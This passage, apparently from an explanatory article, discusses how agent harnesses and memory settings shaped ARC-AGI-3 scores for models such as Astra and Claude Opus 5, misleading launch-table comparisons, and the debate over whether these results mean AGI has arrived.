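Even higher scores have come from harnesses that give a model more than its own history. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents. Its announcement, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

The Strands team ran the test itself and did not mention any verification by ARC Prize, which by default does not verify outside results. The team did not name the task set, but its 25 games match the number in the public set, whereas ARC Prize's 30.16% comes from the semi-private one. Others can repeat the test with the team's published code. Still, the result shows at most that Opus 5 can finish the public games with this harness, and anyone can study those games in advance.

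The difference in task sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder. The tools are a more likely explanation. The harness records every move in a file, and Opus 5 can search that file and write programs to analyse it. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. A program that simulates the game lets a model test a plan without using actions, and the score counts only actions.

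According to the published code, the harness creates a new agent for each batch of moves. The agent has to recover what it needs from the log and its own files, so the harness works without carrying private reasoning between batches. Retained reasoning may therefore be one of several components that can supply the same ability. Nvidia also reported that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness of its own.

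ARC Prize tested Astra in a similar set-up called PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### What the Standard harness takes away

The two sets of scores have two possible explanations. Either the Adapter supplied something that Astra lacked, or the Standard harness did not provide a memory that OpenAI had trained the model to use.

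ARC Prize's description of the Standard harness supports the view that Astra lacked something. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A person with severe amnesia might get by with a good notebook, and someone who couldn't keep one would be missing a real skill. Astra has some of that skill. Its notes include instructions such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and ARC Prize found them more precise and compact than other models' notes.

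OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries of long conversations, and runs them the same way in its products. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes summarising as the default in the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

OpenAI's reading is more convincing on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The Adapter is therefore very different from the harness that led ARC Prize to exclude custom software. The Decoder reported that researchers working with Duke University built that harness by hand, and that Claude Opus 4.6 used it to score 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Memory handling alone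 cannot explain Astra's score either, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings.

ARC Prize's reading still matters to anyone who wants to use a model without its developer's software. Testing whether a model can manage its own notes also makes sense, as long as people don't treat the score as a measure of everything the model can learn.

How fast progress seems to have been depends on which reading one accepts. If models tested with the Standard harness lacked memory they normally have, the very low scores of early 2026 were partly due to the test conditions, and the rise to 99.9% in September overstates how much the models improved.

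A harness can also raise a model's score without helping it accumulate learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports an experiment with another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Prime Agent, a harness that can store material for later use. On a series of ARC-AGI-3 tasks, the model solved 25.8% of the levels alone and 65.8% with the harness. When the researchers wiped what the harness had stored, the figure was still 65.8%. The harness evidently helped the model play better, but not by preserving what it had learned. Prime Agent differs from the Provider Adapter, so this result doesn't explain Astra's score, but it shows why a test of lasting memory needs a version with the memory wiped.

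### Comparing scores from different harnesses

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. According to the website Noqta, Chollet allowed general settings that are open to all users but prohibited harnesses made to solve the benchmark.

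OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9%, scored with OpenAI's harness, next to Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard one. A footnote mentioned Astra's harness, but many reports repeated the comparison and left out the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage and gave the fair comparison of 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement, compared with nearly thirteenfold in OpenAI's table.

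Unequal conditions also affect comparisons outside games. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new Astra model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. The two models ran at different effort settings. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which another model ran in Fable's place.

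### Whether AGI had arrived

Within days of Astra's release, Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position. It called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Even so, Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

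Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive and was pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

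The AGI Society's review of 10 September notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It lists proposed tests ranging from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and holding down a job. In one, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found evidence on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. For the imitation game, the review lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

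The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Around the time of Huang's statement, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped to formalise and check it, so the proof would not be Astra's discovery even if it is correct.
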